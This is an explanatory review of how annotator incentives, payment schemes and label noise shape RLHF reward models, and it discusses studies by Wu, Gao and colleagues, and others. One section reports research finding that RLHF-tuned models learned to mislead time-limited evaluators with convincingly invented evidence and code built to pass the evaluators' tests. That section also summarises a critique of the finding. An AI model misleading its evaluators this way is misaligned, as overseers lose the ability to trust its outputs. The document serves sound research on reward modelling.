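Gold questions cover only pairs with an obvious answer. For other pairs, a developer can compare different annotators' labels. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays an annotator whose label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. It encourages honesty as long as each annotator's own opinion is also their best guess of what others will say.

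Annotators who hold a minority view often know it. Suppose an annotator prefers a brief answer but expects 70% of colleagues to choose the detailed one. If the bonus depends on matching a random colleague's label, the annotator expects to win it 30% of the time by labeling honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the detailed answer. If everyone reasons this way, a 70–30 split turns into unanimous support for the detailed answer, and the reward model learns a far stronger preference than people have.

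Peer prediction still compares annotators with their colleagues, but it is meant to make honesty pay even for those with minority opinions. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) recounts that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, using proper scoring rules, which are formulas that pay forecasters most when they state their true beliefs. The developer turns each annotator's label into a forecast of a colleague's label and pays the annotator according to how accurate the forecast is.

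In the example, suppose everyone knows that 70% of people prefer the detailed answer. An annotator's own opinion is weak evidence of what others think, so annotators who prefer the detailed answer expect 75% of colleagues to choose it, and those who prefer the brief one expect 58%. The developer also knows these figures and pays a dollar minus the squared error of the forecast, counting a colleague's choice of the detailed answer as 1 and the brief one as 0.

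An annotator who prefers the brief answer earns more by saying so, even though she expects most colleagues to disagree with her. If she reports honestly, the forecast is 58%, which matches her belief, and she earns 75.7 cents on average. If she pretends to prefer the detailed answer, the forecast is 75% and her average drops to 72.9 cents.

Reading the answers pays less than three cents more than not reading them, which may not cover the effort. If all annotators choose the detailed answer without reading, the 75% forecast is always close and everyone earns 94 cents, compared with an average of 80 cents for honest annotators. The lazy arrangement is also stable, because anyone who deviates from it earns less.

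*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a simple, repeated peer-prediction game. The workers reported one of two signals and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They told the truth less often than workers who had no financial reason to be truthful, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false reports.

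The result doesn't rule out peer prediction for preference labels. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that reporting the signal took little effort, and that nobody told the workers that honest reporting was also an equilibrium. A real developer would encourage honesty, but annotators who work on similar items for weeks have more time than experimental subjects to discover which reports earn the most.

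In a related method, Bayesian truth serum, annotators also predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out more common than predicted. The developer doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, but annotators must answer a second question for every pair.

Newer schemes use several items at once so that lazy agreement earns nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains the idea using mutual information, a measure of how much one person's labels reveal about another's. Annotators earn more when their labels have more mutual information with a colleague's, and distorting or discarding their own judgement can only reduce it.

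A simple version adds a bonus when two annotators agree on the same pair and deducts the same amount when one annotator's label on one pair matches the other's label on an unrelated pair. If everyone clicks on the first answer, they agree on everything, and the bonus and the deduction cancel out. Annotators who flip coins also earn nothing on average. Two careful annotators who each choose the better answer 73% of the time agree on 61% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 11% of the bonus on average.

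*Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs payments of this kind for comparisons. It aims to guarantee that honest reporting is stable and pays at least as well as any other strategy that all annotators share. If all annotators reverse their labels, marking the worse answer as better, they earn the same as honest annotators because they agree just as often. The developer can't tell the two cases apart without outside knowledge.

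Guarantees like this cover people who have formed a judgement and are deciding what to report, but not people who go by length without forming one. If everyone always picks the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 50% of the bonus. Under the simple version of the scheme, this shortcut pays more than four times as much as careful reading. Length is real information that annotators share, and the scheme rewards it in the same way as shared information about quality.

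### Exaggerating to steer the model

Some annotators may care about what the model learns as well as their pay. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own.

Suppose three annotators each state the probability that A is the better answer, and the developer takes the average. Two of them say 40%. The third believes the probability is 60%, but saying so would make the average only 47%. She wants the average to match her belief, so she says 100%, which raises it to 60%.

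Annotators can't exaggerate a preference in an ordinary two-way choice. They can only lie by reversing the label, which moves the result away from what they prefer. When annotators also rate preference strength, one who finds A slightly better can mark it as much better. The extra information that makes strength scales valuable also gives annotators more influence to abuse.

Hao and Duan show that with plain averaging, the total loss compared with following the most accurate annotator grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the developer never learns whom to trust. They instead adjust each annotator's weight over time so that annotators do best by reporting honestly. The total loss then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce 10 times the loss.

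They support the method with proofs and simulations but don't test it on human annotators. The method also assumes that some annotators are more accurate than others, which is hard to apply when people simply want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that methods designed to resist misreporting trade off encouraging honesty against the quality of the final model.

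Most paid annotators have little reason to go to this trouble, because each has as little influence on a large model as the contractor who sabotaged labels.

### Experiments on pay

The theory predicts that a well-designed bonus makes annotators more careful, but the largest experiment here found no such effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people on Prolific to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Each person reviewed ten tables, and the last seven counted towards their score.

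A random half of the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75. The offer had no meaningful effect on their accuracy or on how many planted errors they caught.

The bonus was a weak incentive. Everyone received £1.95 for the task, and a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, about 4% of that. A contest for the top tenth also gives little encouragement to people who expect to finish in the middle. Beck and colleagues mention both possibilities and add that people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for them.

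The results by type of error support the third explanation. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes and wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In another table, where the suggestion was correct for a technical reason, only 21% accepted it. Coin flips would have scored 50% on both of these harder kinds of item. The participants were making a shared mistake, which can't happen under the coin-flip model and which a bonus for effort wouldn't fix.

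The experiment also varied the effort that each answer required. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, although their overall accuracy didn't fall because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Similarly, if a preference interface asked for a written reason only when an annotator chose "much better", annotators might choose "slightly better" to avoid typing.

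Earlier studies of online piecework disagree about bonuses. According to a summary by Beck and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2015) found that performance-based pay increased engagement, while Shaw and colleagues (2011) and Yin and colleagues (2013) found no effect. Other studies found that higher fixed pay doesn't consistently improve labels and that the effect of pay depends on the task, so any of these results may not hold for preference labels. The three bonus studies also predate the use of such labels to tune chatbots.

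The emissions task transfers poorly to preference labelling because experts had already established a correct answer for every table, so the researchers could rank participants by accuracy and pay the best. The gold-question experiment was closer to preference labelling, but it also used pairs chosen for their clear answers. On an ordinary pair, a bonus has to reward agreement with an expert, a colleague or the annotator's own earlier label, and each of these can favour a shortcut or a popular opinion over careful reading. Neither experiment compared annotators who were offered such a bonus with annotators who were not.

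## How distorted labels change reward models

Most studies of formats, deadlines and pay measure only their effects on labels. To find out how distorted labels affect reward models, researchers usually corrupt labels on purpose, train reward models on them and compare these models with ones trained on the uncorrupted labels.

### Reversing labels at random

After the human swap experiment, Wu ran a study of this kind on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training comparisons, reversing the winner and loser in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), several times each from different random seeds, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

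The average score gap (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's) halved at about 16% label corruption in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. In the smaller model, it started at about 67% and dropped by 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, when the labels contain no information.

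A developer who measured only accuracy would probably miss the damage. At 10% corruption, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Corruption may not explain all of these differences, because two clean models trained from different seeds would also disagree on some pairs. Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they require several trained models or a clean one for comparison.

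Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset, that affected the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

The labels contained errors even before Wu deliberately reversed some of them. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noisy.

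### Why accuracy can hold while score gaps shrink

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the better answer, and a developer then reverses a random fraction ε of the labels. The better answer's new share is:

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If ε is below a half, any share above 50% stays above 50%, so accuracy can stay the same. But the share moves closer to 50%, which shrinks the fitted gap, as in the earlier example of stray clicks. The table shows the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would fit and how many times more labels a developer would need to tell which of two nearly equal answers is better.

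| Labels reversed | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 25× |
| 45% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 100× |

As with forced choices, smaller gaps matter mainly in reinforcement learning, where a developer can lower the penalty for drift to compensate. Unequal shrinking is harder to correct. At 10% corruption, a gap of 3 loses 39% of its size and a gap of 1 loses 22%, so the reward for fixing a serious error falls by a larger share than the reward for a minor improvement.

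By this formula, a gap of 3 shrinks by half when about 15% of labels are reversed, and a tiny gap does so at 25%. The smaller model's 16% fits this range. The larger model's 33% is above the 25% maximum for a perfectly fitted model, so details of the training or of Wu's curve fitting must have contributed. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. Production reward models typically have at least 7 billion parameters, so neither result shows directly how label noise would affect them.

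### How the error rate affects tuned models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect the language model itself. They used Direct Preference Optimization to tune a small model, T5-Large, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering helpfully in a dialogue. A larger reward model stood in for true human preferences. The researchers used it to produce the labels, then added errors to them. They also used it to judge whether the tuned model's answers were better than the starting model's.

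Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at a 45% error rate, with a win rate above one half, but made the model worse at 50%.

The last column of the table suggests why the decline speeds up. To keep the same precision, a developer needs 1.8 times as many labels when the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and four times as many when it rises from 40% to 45%. The datasets stayed the same size, so the tuned models got worse.

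Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers, which look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The study included more than 12,000 training runs. In one part, they used 40,000 labels at six noise levels, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong, and then had each reward model choose the best of 500 answers.

Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. The annotators were simulated with existing reward models and made most of their mistakes on close pairs. Extra noise in this simulation divides every true gap by the same factor, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, so the formula's weakness at high error rates must come from limited data or from training.

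The studies suggest that reports of robustness and of harm often differ because they measure different things. Wu cites Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), who found reward models robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of labels were randomly reversed. Wu's accuracy figures are consistent with this, but the score gaps show damage at much lower reversal rates. Gao and colleagues' win rates fall slowly at first and then quickly as errors increase. The errors in these studies didn't systematically favor longer or shorter answers, so the studies don't show how well reward models tolerate a bias that annotators share.

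### Whether errors on close pairs do the most harm

Annotators who must choose between two answers are most likely to guess when the answers are nearly equal. To test whether errors on these close pairs do more damage than errors on other pairs, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest.

Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, close to the 44% when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps changed the ranking of only 23% of test pairs. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones.

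Guesses do less harm than deliberate reversals. An annotator who guesses on 30% of pairs reverses only about half of those labels, or 15% of the total. The guesses also split evenly between the two answers, whereas deliberate reversals all favor the worse answer. On very close pairs, even careful annotators do little better than chance, so replacing their labels with guesses loses very little information.

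Gao and colleagues tested errors that more closely resemble guessing. In two of their three error types, mistakes clustered on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, these two types did no more measurable harm than randomly reversed labels.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) also cast doubt on Wu's conclusion, using the same Anthropic dataset. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, they trained an initial reward model and sorted the training pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses. They then had GPT-4 judge each of 512 sampled pairs 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, but 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

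When Lin and colleagues trained reward models only on small-gap pairs, accuracy fell below 50%. When they dropped those pairs instead, the reward models were about as accurate as ones trained on a random subset of the same size, but the language models tuned with them improved. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the 60% of pairs that had the largest gaps. The researchers reported the best of several cut-offs, so the gain may be overstated.

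If labels on close pairs contain so little useful information, reversing them should do little damage, as the Bradley-Terry formula also predicts. Reversing the labels on a pair lowers the better answer's share of them from 52.5% to 47.5% when the true difference in reward is 0.1, but from 95% to 5% when the difference is 3.

Wu doesn't explain how the gaps for this test were calculated. Elsewhere in the paper, a gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score, which can be negative. By that definition, the smallest gaps would belong to pairs where a reward model scored the annotator's rejected response far above the chosen one. Reversing those labels would make them match the model's scores, so this definition doesn't explain the damage either. The result needs independent replication before developers rely on it.

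Close pairs can still waste an annotation budget. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt and used only the two ranked in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selected answers. Two answers picked at random were about as close on average, so ordinary datasets may contain many such pairs.

The evidence therefore points to a modest cost from honest guesses, and shared habits such as favouring length remain the greater concern.

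### Longer answers and rising scores

Wu found that reward models can come to favour longer responses even when the added label errors are random. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 in the model trained without added errors, 0.22 at both 10% and 20% corruption, and 0.29 at 30%.

At 50% it fell back to 0.15, although the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.39. Wu describes the overall change as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but those figures come from two different measures. The increase up to 30% is easier to interpret because it is on a single measure.

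Random reversals don't favour longer answers, so this pattern didn't come directly from the labels. Perhaps the network already responded to length, and this tendency became more visible as the signal about quality weakened.

Even a moderate correlation between score and length can matter when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. If scores follow a bell curve and Wu's correlations hold among answers to the same prompt, the highest-scoring of 64 answers would be about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average with the clean model, and 0.7 with the model trained at 30% corruption.

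Wu also tested best-of-n selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answers it rated highest, and the uncorrupted reward model scored the selected answers. With clean training labels, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%.

The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more answers. This is unavoidable because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first 32, even if all of them are random. A rising reward score therefore isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

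Wu's uncorrupted model is also an imperfect judge. It was trained on the same dataset, and it scored its own selections, which gave them an advantage. The experiment shows that corrupted models stop selecting the answers the uncorrupted model scores highest, but nobody asked people which answers were better.

### Tuning against evaluators with little time

Bias can also matter after the reward model is finished, if tuning teaches the language model to write answers that people wrongly accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two older models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B.

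In the first task, the language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who earned more for correct judgements.

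For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model when its code passed two simple tests, because the evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests. The table shows what changed after tuning.

| Reward used for tuning | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
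|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators made more mistakes after tuning even though they tried just as hard. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned models presented invented evidence more convincingly and wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the resulting models misled people far less often.

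These results don't show what deadlines do to preference labels, because the three- and ten-minute limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to any annotators whose labels were used for the three rewards. The experiment also had no group of evaluators with more time, so it can't show how much the limits contributed to the errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise more serious doubts in a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage during tuning, so neither model could check whether an answer was correct. The language model received only the opening of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these excerpts as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

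Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70% during tuning, and the reward no longer increased while correctness fell.

Cutting the passages again brought accuracy back close to chance, but accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but not all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

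In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said that leaving out the passages simulated real evaluators, who can't check a long text in limited time. The comparison has some merit, but even a hurried person can look up a few claims, and these reward models couldn't look up any. The experiment is therefore best read as an extreme case, in which the reward comes from a judge who sees the argument but not the facts. It doesn't reliably show how much an ordinary deadline would mislead evaluators.

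### What noise-robust training assumes

Developers can try to make training less sensitive to bad labels. The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. If the developer assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the loss becomes:

loss = −0.9 ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) − 0.1 ln P(rejected preferred to chosen)

For a pair with a single label, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so it keeps the reward model from becoming extremely confident because of one annotator's click. But it doesn't recover the true gap.

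A noise-corrected loss tries to do that. It subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

corrected loss = [0.9 × loss for the recorded label − 0.1 × loss for the opposite label] / 0.8

If exactly 10% of labels are reversed at random, the average of this loss equals the loss on clean labels. Wu points out that such corrections assume the pattern of errors can be identified. If annotators' errors depend on response length, a correction built for random reversals can make the bias worse.

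In the table, the shorter answer is truly better by 1. The last column uses the earlier example of hasty annotators, who overrate the longer answer by 1.5.

| Training method | Fitted gap with 10% random reversals | Fitted gap with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.78 | −0.50 |
| Label smoothing | 0.61 | −0.40 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 1.00 | −0.63 |

The correction recovers the true gap when the errors are random. With length bias, it increases the longer answer's undeserved lead, because it corrects for random mistakes, which would make a preference look weaker than it is. Smoothing reduces the lead but doesn't reverse it. More general ways of limiting overfitting also have mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally failed to offset label errors, and that increasing dropout (randomly disabling parts of the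 network during training) made the tuned model worse.

Filtering worked better in their experiments. They kept only pairs where the estimated probability of a preference was above a threshold. An 80% threshold discarded more than half the data but improved the tuned model when errors clustered on close pairs. It didn't help with random reversals, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same reward model that defined the true preferences.

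In practice, a developer would have to filter with a reward model trained on the flawed labels, as Lin and colleagues did. Suppose that the two answers in every pair truly differ by 1, the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and annotators always overrate the longer answer by 1.5. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer 2.5 higher when it is better and 0.5 higher when it is worse.

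A filter that keeps only pairs with rating gaps above 1 removes all the pairs where the shorter answer is better. The longer answer's share of the labels rises from 77% to 92%, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns to score longer answers higher. The same would happen with fluency or tidy formatting if annotators used those as shortcuts.

The filtered labels would also look more consistent, since annotators agree most often when the shortcut and the real difference favor the same response. The developer needs information from outside the dataset to detect the problem, such as labels from unhurried annotators on some of the same pairs. Removing the influence of length wouldn't be a safe substitute, because some people want the extra detail.
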